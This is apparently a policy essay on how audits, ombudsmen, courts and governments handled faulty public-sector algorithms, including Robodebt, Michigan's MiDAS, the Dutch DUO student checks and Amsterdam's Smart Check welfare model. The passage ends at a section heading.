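The scheme would treat her as having hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she would appear to owe $450 per fortnight, or $5,850 in all. She actually owed nothing. To prove it, she might need payslips from a job she had left years earlier, because the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year.

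Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. An auditor could see the problem without the code or any knowledge of machine learning. The legal question was also fairly simple: did social security law allow the department to use an average instead of a person's actual earnings each fortnight? Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

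### What the Ombudsman did not see

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt on 10 January 2017 after receiving many complaints. The office could investigate without an invitation and had a legal power to request documents. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), it asked the department for records that included legal advice. The department paused the scheme that month to make improvements.

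The Ombudsman's report in April identified several flaws but did not call averaging unlawful. The anti-corruption commission says the report found that the scheme complied with legal and policy requirements. The department then resumed the scheme, which continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government later canceled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money it had collected.

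The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to obtain evidence, found that officials had concealed crucial information from the Ombudsman. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that income averaging might not be consistent with social security law. An official did not mention this advice when meeting the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017, and officials left it out of their reply to the first request for documents.

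The Ombudsman later received the 2014 advice together with newer, incorrect advice that a lawyer had written under pressure. Officials claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that the department had since changed how it planned to use averaging. The commission found these claims false. It also found that officials had deliberately withheld the lawyers' 2014 instructions, which would have shown that the advice did concern the scheme.

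In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a former deputy secretary had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to do so. It did not refer the case for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

### Was the problem information or power?

The missing documents only partly explain why the April report left the issue out. With the 2014 advice and the instructions behind it, the Ombudsman could have shown that government lawyers had doubted this method before the scheme began, which would have made the issue much harder to omit.

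The Ombudsman also had limited powers. An ombudsman can investigate and recommend, but can't cancel a debt or make a binding ruling on what a law means. Even if the office had received every document, it would have needed the department, a minister or a court to stop the scheme.

But the Ombudsman also made little use of the information and powers it had. The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt* reports that a senior staff member had concerns about averaging but could not persuade the acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include them in the final report. The final report also left out the draft's questions about legality. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). A referral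 might have produced a legal ruling more than two years earlier.

The office could also have paid for independent legal advice. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* recounts that the Royal Commission criticized the decision not to do so and found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". A review can look like approval even if it does not address whether the scheme is lawful.

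The Dutch method might not have done better. Its questions include whether an algorithm complies with current law, so an auditor would probably have asked about the legal basis for averaging. But the auditor would have relied on documents and interviews, and officials could have given the same false explanation. To discover that it was false, the auditor would have needed either a lawyer to read the statute independently or a few people's payslips to compare with their supposed debts.

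Australia has since changed how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, following the Royal Commission's recommendations. The anti-corruption commission believes the changes should be enough to prevent similar misconduct. The changes address the withholding of information, but they would not make a cautious ombudsman publish doubts about a scheme's legality.

### Who has the staff and money?

Audit offices need people who understand law, privacy, statistics and IT, and few individuals know all four. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that no single field gives a complete picture, so the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) uses mixed teams. The court began investing in data-driven audit methods in 2021, according to its *Geïntegreerd Verslag 2022* (2023).

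*Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the five-country catalogue, is for auditors who have some knowledge of quantitative methods but are not necessarily experts in machine learning. This makes it practical for an ordinary audit office, though an auditor at that level might struggle to spot a subtle fault in a large neural network. Auditors may also lack experience. The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* reports that the office's audits were not finding many machine learning models used for decisions.

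Local government has fewer resources. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that only a few Dutch local audit offices examined AI, and only occasionally. Some local council members also doubted they knew enough about AI. But local auditors can be effective. In 2021, Rotterdam's audit office warned the city that its algorithms created a serious risk of discrimination.

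Agencies lack staff too. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe one small team that was trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments. They don't report the staffing or cost of the Court's own audits, so another government would find it hard to plan a budget from their account.

Caputo proposes to split the work between agencies and courts. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update to a system effectively changed the rule the agency was applying, the agency would have to follow a new legal procedure. Courts would base their deference to agencies less on general expertise and more on whether the agencies had audited their AI against set standards. Caputo calls a government "scrutable" if the people who oversee it can understand what it does and who is responsible.

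An agency could use one good audit to support thousands of decisions, which would make the cost easier to justify. But the agency would need its own audit staff, and a judge would need an outside expert to evaluate their work. Otherwise a court might accept a weak audit, just as the judge in *U.S. v. Anderson* counted DNA software's compliance with a weak standard in its favor. Caputo also points out that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce while agencies adopt AI faster.

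A new US regulator might not be independent enough to provide an outside check. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) differs because it works for Congress.

### Does independence lead to better findings?

Independence helps an auditor publish an unwelcome result, but it doesn't determine what the auditor looks for. Two bodies outside the police examined the Dutch Crime Anticipation System. In 2021 the justice inspectorate read the code and found it clear and mostly in line with good programming practice. In 2022 the Court found that the police did not check the system for bias and had not assessed its effects on privacy. Both findings could be right, because well-written code can still make biased predictions.

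New York's hiring law offers a similar comparison. The state comptroller found far more problems than the city department that had reviewed the same audits. The comptroller was freer to embarrass the city, but the department's review had also been careless, so greater effort could explain the difference as well as greater independence could.

Outsiders without legal powers sometimes get faster results than official auditors. In 2023 the Dutch news organization Follow the Money and a university professor examined a police tool that predicted whether a person would become violent. The police had used it since 2015 without evaluating how well it worked, according to Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*. The police withdrew it immediately. NL Times (2023) reported that they had planned to reassess the tool but decided not to because they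 doubted it was useful. An agency may readily abandon a tool it no longer values, so this case doesn't prove that journalists are generally more effective than auditors.

The evidence comes mostly from individual cases that are not typical. Robodebt became famous because it harmed so many people, while the best accounts of successful audits come from the offices that did them. Internal audits that led agencies to fix a fault quietly would rarely become public, so self-assessment may work better than the published record suggests. To find out, a government could have agency staff and an outside auditor examine the same systems separately, then compare their findings.

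## What happens when an audit finds a fault?

After an audit finds a fault, someone must still publish the finding, repair or stop the system, reopen the decisions it influenced and compensate the people it harmed. Auditors usually control only publication.

| Step | Who can usually make it happen | Who can usually only ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing the finding | An official auditor, for its own reports | A hired firm whose client owns the report |
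| Getting a reply from the agency | The legislature | The auditor |
| Repairing or stopping the system | The agency, its minister, a court, or a regulator with that power | The auditor, an ombudsman, journalists |
| Reopening past decisions | The agency, or a court for people who appeal in time | The auditor, an ombudsman, people who missed the deadline |
| Paying compensation | The government, or a court where the law allows damages | The auditor, an ombudsman, most of the people harmed |

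An official auditor's recommendations are advice. In the US, the head of a federal agency must tell Congress in writing, within 180 days, what the agency has done about a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, but the reply can be that the agency disagrees. In the Netherlands, agencies whose algorithms failed the Court of Audit's tests could keep using those algorithms during repairs.

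### Waivers and fines

The US federal memorandum M-25-21 seems stricter, because agencies must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet its requirements. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing after concluding that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations.

There are good reasons to allow some waivers. People could die if an agency had to stop using a tool that helped rescuers find people after an earthquake while someone finished the paperwork. But the process is weak because the person who signs the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the tool. An inspector general who found that the agency had never tested a system for bias could criticize the waiver but not cancel it.

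Article 99(8) of the EU's AI Act leaves each member state to decide "to what extent administrative fines may be imposed on public authorities". Welfare offices in two member states could therefore break the same rule with the same software, and only one might face a fine. The Act does allow fines on the EU's own institutions.

A government could reasonably argue that fining a welfare office only moves public money around and leaves less for claimants. But the fine comes out of the office's own budget, so its managers have a reason to avoid one. National authorities can also order an organization to correct a non-compliant system, even if they cannot fine it. Most of these duties have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how often agencies will obey such orders without the threat of a fine.

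### How Michigan accused 40,000 people of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The $52 million system decided who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked its decisions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michiganders falsely accused of jobless fraud to share in $20M settlement* (2024).

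One of the people it accused was Grant Bauserman, whose case the Michigan Supreme Court describes in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested in time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had reviewed the information he sent. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and later returned his money.

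The state's Auditor General published two audits of the agency in 2016. The February audit showed that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The April audit found that the agency did not give people enough detail to defend themselves and kept sending notices to addresses where earlier letters had been undeliverable. The agency agreed with each finding, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*.

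The computer-only accusations ended before the audits could stop them, because the agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case in August 2015. By then, local television reporters had covered the false accusations for months. The audits added an official account of the problem that the agency accepted, but the agency still had to decide what to do about the people it had already accused.

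Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different groups of cases.

| Cases | Fraud findings that did not stand | Who checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeals examined in the February 2016 audit | 92% | Judges |
| Computer-only cases in a first review, 2016 | 93% | The agency |
| All 40,195 computer-only cases without an appeal, 2017 | 85% | The agency |
| 22,589 cases that the computer started and then referred to an investigator, 2017 | 44% | The agency |

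The first figure comes from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure may overstate the general error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Michigan Public (2016) reported the second figure and said that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had demanded that the state look at all the other cases.

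The agency did so. The last two rows come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). These figures are the most useful because they cover everyone who had not appealed, though the agency was checking its own decisions. Together they imply that about 44,000 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%, were wrong. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

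The agency explained that in most cases where a fraud finding was reversed, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Some people may therefore still have had to repay the benefits, though they would not have owed the penalties for fraud.

### Nine years to damages

A refund returns the money but doesn't compensate someone who missed rent payments while the agency had it. Bauserman and others sued in 2015, arguing that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. The state fought the case for seven years:

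- **July 2017.** The Court of Appeals rejected the claims as too late.
- **2019.** The state supreme court ruled that the six-month time limit began when the agency first took a person's property. This saved the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe, but not that of a third plaintiff, Karl Williams.
- **December 2019.** The Court of Appeals ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages.
- **July 2022.** The supreme court agreed, by four votes to three.
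- **October 2022.** The state settled for $20 million.
- **January 2024.** A judge gave the settlement final approval.

Much of this delay came from a dispute over whether people could sue the state for damages at all. The majority held that they can, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenting justices argued that only the legislature should create such claims. Their view has some force because legislators control the budget that pays for damages, but it would have left the plaintiffs to seek compensation from the same state that had wronged them. The third dissenter would have applied an existing test that sometimes allowed courts to award damages, and concluded that this case did not meet it.

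The ruling does not help people outside Michigan. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that the US Supreme Court has all but ended damages claims that rest directly on the federal constitution. Someone harmed by a federal agency's algorithm would generally need an act of Congress that allows the claim.

Electing a critic of the agency as attorney general did not speed up the case either. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" while running for the office in 2018, but appealed to the supreme court on the state's behalf after taking office.

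The settlement covered only people who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves. The plaintiffs' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, put their number at just over 3,000 in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. They would receive an average of about $6,600 each before legal fees. The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, so more than nine in ten of them got nothing from the settlement, although many had received refunds.

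### How the Dutch established that student checks were biased

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who had only pretended to move out, it used a process that the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) describes in four steps:

1. A program gave each student risk points based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted students into six risk categories.
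2. DUO employees went through the list and chose whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the student's address or questioned the neighbors.
4. DUO decided whether the student had to repay the grant, and sometimes added a fine.

Students had challenged these decisions for years. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that of about 10,000 students accused over a decade, 6,000 appealed and 20% of them won. Students also won a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases. A judge could examine what an inspector had seen at one address, but a single case would not show that DUO visited some groups far more often than others.

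In June 2023, journalists reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The education minister stopped the selection process immediately, and DUO switched to checking students at random. The ministry commissioned the consulting firm PwC to investigate. PwC concluded that DUO had probably checked applicants from neighborhoods where many residents had a migration background more often than their risk profiles justified.

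DUO also hired Algorithm Audit, a nonprofit, which examined whether the risk factors predicted misuse. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, so the researchers could compare the program's predictions with what inspectors found in those samples. Age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance from the parents' home had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

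The clearest evidence of bias came in May 2024, after the national statistics office supplied data on students' migration backgrounds. The program had labeled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Employees then selected them for home visits six times as often, a larger gap that an audit of the program alone would have missed. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees had caused this gap deliberately. Their instructions may have contributed, for example by telling them to skip student residences.

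### From one court ruling to 10,000 repayments

The minister had already concluded in March 2024 that the process was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that seemingly neutral criteria had put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. The government apologized. That October, a court in Overijssel ruled in one student's case that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision.

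Two weeks later a new minister, Eppo Bruins, told parliament that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the process between 2012 and June 2023. Only about 80 cases were still before the courts, and 23 people had asked DUO to reopen a closed case. The decision covered about 10,000 students, most of whom would not have to do anything.

The audits had legal as well as political consequences. Dutch law requires DUO to reconsider a closed case if there are new facts that the student could not have raised earlier. Bruins judged that the discrimination was such a fact, because only the work of PwC and Algorithm Audit had revealed it.

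The ministry expected to repay €47 million, or about €4,700 per student, and to spend another €14 million on administration. In February 2025 Bruins announced a first payment totaling about €200,000, by which time several dozen students had applied to have their penalties overturned, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). The main program started in September 2025. Before that, DUO had to build new IT systems and go through all 10,000 files, partly because some former students were behind on their loans, according to DUO's *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026*.

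Compensation came later. In April 2026 a third minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was liable for the harm that DUO's decisions had caused. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out what it will offer:

| Group | Number | Offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students whom DUO penalized | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
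| Students who had a home visit but no penalty | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Students visited during trials from 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | €500 or €2,000, if they come forward |

Students who accept the standard offer give up any further claim, while those who choose an individual assessment give up the standard offer and may end up with less. The ministry set aside €4 million for independent legal help with this choice. Some former students doubted that DUO could judge their claims objectively, but the ministry left DUO in charge because the agency could handle repayments and compensation together.

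The ministry expects compensation to cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration. With the earlier €61 million, the whole remedy should cost about €141 million, of which around €54 million will not go to students. The ministry's April 2026 letter does not include a count of students already repaid. The ministry expects DUO to finish the repayments in 2028 and the last individual assessments in 2030.

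### Was the Dutch remedy really faster?

The Dutch government accepted responsibility much sooner, but it has not clearly returned people's money sooner.

| Event | MiDAS | DUO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First major challenge | Lawsuit in 2015 | Press reports in June 2023 |
| Outcome for past decisions | Agency finished reviewing cases in August 2017 | Minister decided in November 2024 to reverse all penalties |
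| Refunds | Under way by August 2017 | Main program from September 2025 to 2028 |
| State agreed to pay damages | October 2022 | April 2026 |
| End of the damages process | Final approval in January 2024 | Expected in 2030 |

The Dutch government agreed to pay damages less than three years after the press reports, while Michigan took about seven years from the start of the lawsuit. But Michigan was already refunding people about two years after the lawsuit began. Many of the Dutch students will wait longer than that, even if DUO meets its schedule.

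The most important difference was what each government asked about past decisions. Michigan's agency examined whether each person had been overpaid and, if so, had intended to commit fraud. The Dutch ministry asked only whether the evidence was lawful, and the answer was the same in every file.

Bruins acknowledged that under the Dutch approach, some students who really did cheat will get their money back, and compensation too. If Michigan's agency had similarly canceled all 40,195 of its computer-only fraud findings at once, it would have dropped about 6,000 that its own review later upheld. But the people accused in the other 34,000 or so would not have had to wait for a case review.

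The law on damages was also clearer in the Netherlands, where an authority is in principle responsible for its unlawful decisions and people can claim for the resulting harm. Michigan's courts first had to decide whether such a claim existed.

Even so, Bruins could have waited for more students to win in court. He expected them to win, and thought acting first would be simpler, cheaper and better for public trust. Michigan's lawyers had more reason to continue the case, because three of the seven supreme court justices eventually agreed with them. Two cases from different legal systems can't show which of these factors mattered most. The quality of the audit wasn't one of them, since Michigan's agency had accepted its auditor's findings in 2016.

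### Decisions that a human signs

Some laws give people stronger rights when a computer decides alone. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's main data protection law, has applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), its safeguards give people the right to receive information about the decision, make their case, have a human intervene and contest the result.

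These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the software strongly influenced the outcome. They probably do not cover DWP's fraud model for benefit advances, because an employee makes every decision to refuse a payment.

The exemption makes sense if people catch the software's mistakes. In Michigan, they caught at most some of them. The agency reversed 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% (nearly 10,000) of those that had gone to an investigator. At DUO, human involvement seems to have made the problem worse, since the gap between groups grew from two to one in the program's results to six to one after employees chose whom to visit. A rule like Article 22C would probably not have covered the DUO decisions.

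People in the UK still have other protections, such as discrimination law and the right to challenge an official decision. Huq argues that an older rule could fill part of the gap. A 1976 case established that officials must take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. The education secretary had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan to replace its selective schools. He doubted that the council could choose pupils in time if it kept those schools, but hadn't found out whether it could manage without the teachers' cooperation.

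Huq argues that courts should apply the rule so that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must also find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, but this is not settled law. The test is also hard for a claimant to meet, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. A published audit could help the claimant, since an agency that kept relying on a system after an auditor found it unreliable would have trouble showing that it had asked the right questions.

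### Who can complain, and who must answer?

An agency can have many duties without giving the public any way to enforce them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, propose four questions for testing any AI rule:

- Who is affected?
- What harm does the government track?
- Where can a person complain?
- Who has the authority to correct the problem?

Inventories and most audits help with the first two. Someone with a wrong benefit decision needs answers to the last two.

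The researchers applied the questions to North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and analyzed 49 documents from 19 states. An AI model helped code the text, and people reviewed the results. North Carolina's framework for responsible use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to send the notice, a manager can discipline the staff, but the framework gives the person who should have received it no legal claim.

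Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina's duties to keep track of its AI systems were already in force, while AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting decisions were still advisory. They warn that inventories and public plans may build trust before people have any binding way to complain, though they present this as a risk to test, not something they observed. The state's July 2026 plan assigns an office and a date to each missing protection, so the gap may be temporary. The researchers interviewed people who advise on policy and did not measure what happened to anyone affected by a system.

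US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction on one point. As Gaikwad and colleagues recount, a 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people about AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. M-25-21 replaced it in 2025, keeping human oversight and appeal but dropping notice and the right to opt out. An appeal is much less useful to people who don't know that software was involved, because they might dispute the facts of the case without asking whether the software misread those facts.

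A right of appeal can fail in practice. People in Michigan could appeal a fraud finding, but not in time if the notice had gone to an old address. California's parolees can appeal an automated risk score only to the county that reported their criminal record, and the county can't change the formula.

### Why organizations abandon algorithms

A faulty system can also end without an official remedy. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms in areas such as welfare, policing, hiring and social media. In 24 of them (60%), at least one organization had stopped using or developing the system by the time of the study. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so this share can't be taken as the success rate of such campaigns in general.

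Researchers have found large, targeted audits very effective. Many organizations cited *Gender Shades*, which tested how accurately commercial facial recognition worked for people of different races and genders, when they suspended use or sale of the technology. Most people doing such audits were outside critics, who often lacked access to the model or to realistic data. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers got around this by working with home care nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients to show how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care.

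The study can't separate the effect of an audit from the effect of the publicity around it. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool it had used for four years to screen child welfare reports. Most owners that abandoned a system did so by choice. Abandonment took much longer, often several years, when courts or regulators forced it. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho worked about 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement over cuts to home care.

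Algorithms in consumer products were also abandoned faster than those that governments used on people who might not know about them. Customers who dislike a chatbot can post a screenshot, but welfare claimants may never see the score an algorithm gives them.

When owners abandoned a system, they usually did not reconsider its past decisions or compensate the people it had harmed. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. One exception was the United Kingdom, where exam boards replaced every grade that an algorithm had assigned in 2020 with teachers' assessments.

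The research ended in early 2024, before the Dutch government decided to reverse DUO's penalties. That decision shows a government can reopen thousands of closed cases without waiting for each person to ask. Other recent cases fit the older pattern better. Dutch police kept using their crime prediction system for three years after it failed an audit, and DWP chose to retrain its fraud model rather than drop it.

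### The case for findings that bind no one

If auditors could order an agency to shut down a system, they would be making decisions that voters expect politicians to make. Suppose an auditor finds that a fraud model wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants. Whether that is too many depends on how much fraud the model prevents and how much trouble a flag causes. An auditor can measure both, but has no special authority to decide how to weigh them. An auditor who ordered a particular repair would also have to judge that repair at the next audit.

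Giving auditors binding powers could also make audits harder to carry out. If a finding could close a program, the agency's lawyers might contest every request for records. An agency has less to lose by cooperating under the current arrangement.

Publicity can also be enough to stop a system. Oregon's department and the Dutch education minister each stopped one without waiting for a court. In 2018, the National Legislative Program Evaluation Society gave Michigan's two audits an award for their impact, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services* (2018).

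This argument is convincing when the disagreement is about policy. It is weaker when a system has produced unlawful decisions, as Robodebt did, because canceling a false debt doesn't require weighing costs and benefits. A court can order the cancellation without turning the auditor into a policymaker, but usually only if someone brings a case. Publicity is also an unreliable substitute, because it depends on a journalist taking an interest. It works best at getting an agency to stop using a system, which the agency can often do cheaply. Repaying 10,000 people is expensive, and most of them may no longer be following the issue.

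## Which changes would make audits work?

Audits of government systems often end in advice that the agency can ignore. The table lists eight proposals for changing that, ranked by the strength of their evidence. None of the evidence comes from comparing similar systems with and without the proposed change, and even the best-supported proposals rest on a handful of cases.

| Proposal | Closest real example | Evidence |
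| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agencies automatically review the decisions a faulty system affected | Michigan and the Dutch government reopened thousands of cases | Direct, from a few cases |
| 2. Someone checks inventories against purchasing and budget records | Outside auditors found unlisted systems in other ways | Direct for outside checks, indirect for purchasing records |
| 3. A named official can suspend each system | A Dutch minister and an Amsterdam alderman stopped systems | Direct, but other officials let faulty systems run |
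| 4. A system that nobody has corrected by a deadline must stop | The IRS was still assessing systems after a federal deadline | Mixed |
| 5. Contracts guarantee audit access, logs and notice of updates | Some US cities refused products when vendors withheld information | Indirect |
| 6. Changes to a system trigger an audit | The gap between men and women in Barcelona changed over time | Indirect |
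| 7. Agencies that refuse auditors access face penalties | GAO had a right of access, but agencies still withheld records | Argument alone |
| 8. Affected people can start an audit | Complaints led the Ombudsman to examine Robodebt | Argument alone |

### Reviewing past decisions automatically

An agency that learned of a serious fault would have to find and reopen every decision the system influenced, even if the person affected had not complained. Few people complain. For example, most of the 10,000 students the Dutch government decided to repay had no open case.

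Such a review can be expensive, and some people who cheated may get their money back. An agency can limit this by canceling decisions as a group only when the same fault affects every file, and otherwise checking them one by one. Either way, it needs records that link each score to a decision.

### Checking inventories against purchasing records

A budget office or auditor would search contracts, card payments and software renewals for products that score or flag people. Any agency that had not listed such a product would have to explain why.

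Outside checks have worked. The inspector general found the SBA's unlisted fraud pilot, and Homeland Security's inventory improved while GAO kept examining it. There is less evidence for checks that use purchasing records, but a search of the SBA's contracts would at least have turned up its $300,000 fraud prevention agreement with Palantir.

The check would mainly take staff time. Its main weakness is that US cities get much of their AI outside formal purchasing, as the procurement study of seven cities found. Card payments and renewals would reveal some of it, but not free tools, donated software or a spreadsheet that an employee built, so whoever does the check would also have to question managers.

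### Who can stop a system, and by when?

A law could name one official for each system and give that person the power to suspend it. This should cost little, because the power can go to an existing official. Such power has worked when the official wanted to use it. The Dutch education minister stopped DUO's selection process immediately, but the state secretary for digitalization let six algorithms keep running after they failed an audit.

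A law could require agencies to switch off any system with a fault they had not corrected by a set date. New York came close to such a rule. The 2024 version, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, required state agencies to stop using any system that an impact assessment found to be discriminatory or biased. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) extended the rule to counties, cities and school districts. Lawmakers repealed both versions before they took effect, the second through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026). According to the Manhattan Institute, the sponsor's memorandum for the first repeal cited concerns that parts of the law were unnecessarily burdensome.

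The best objection is that a sudden stop can hurt people too. If a benefits office lost its software overnight, claimants might wait weeks for money. A rule could allow one short extension, but someone outside the office would have to approve it, or the extension would become another waiver.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a stopping rule when it developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. Caseworkers normally made this choice. An investigator could then request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

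The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid facts that could stand in for these, such as postal codes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes it easier to see how each fact affects the score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

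The city took many precautions. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, used the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework and trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes three human checks on a flagged application. One employee decided whether it needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the final decision. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

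In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised Amsterdam to stop the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The project continued, but according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the developers responded by removing potentially discriminatory variables. The council had objected to year of birth, for example.

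The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. The original model's results show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom the model flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

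A larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, but non-Dutch applicants did worse on every other measure. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### How the bias changed direction

Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

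The developers tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. If a non-Western applicant had needed investigation, the case now counted for less, and if the applicant had not, it counted for more. They did the opposite for Western applicants. When they repeated the test, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. But the gap grew between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

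In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but its selections were hardly any better.

The extra investigations probably happened because the cutoff of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it would have helped. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

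The city's research site gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, false positives fell and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about performance contradicts the findings of Lighthouse Reports, which used the city's own totals. The two accounts of bias may be compatible, though. For example, if 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the women's rate would be about 22% higher. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. If the model made more mistakes with the same percentage gap, chance would be a less likely explanation.

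In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The project manager thought the team needed about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024.

### Was Smart Check a success or a waste?

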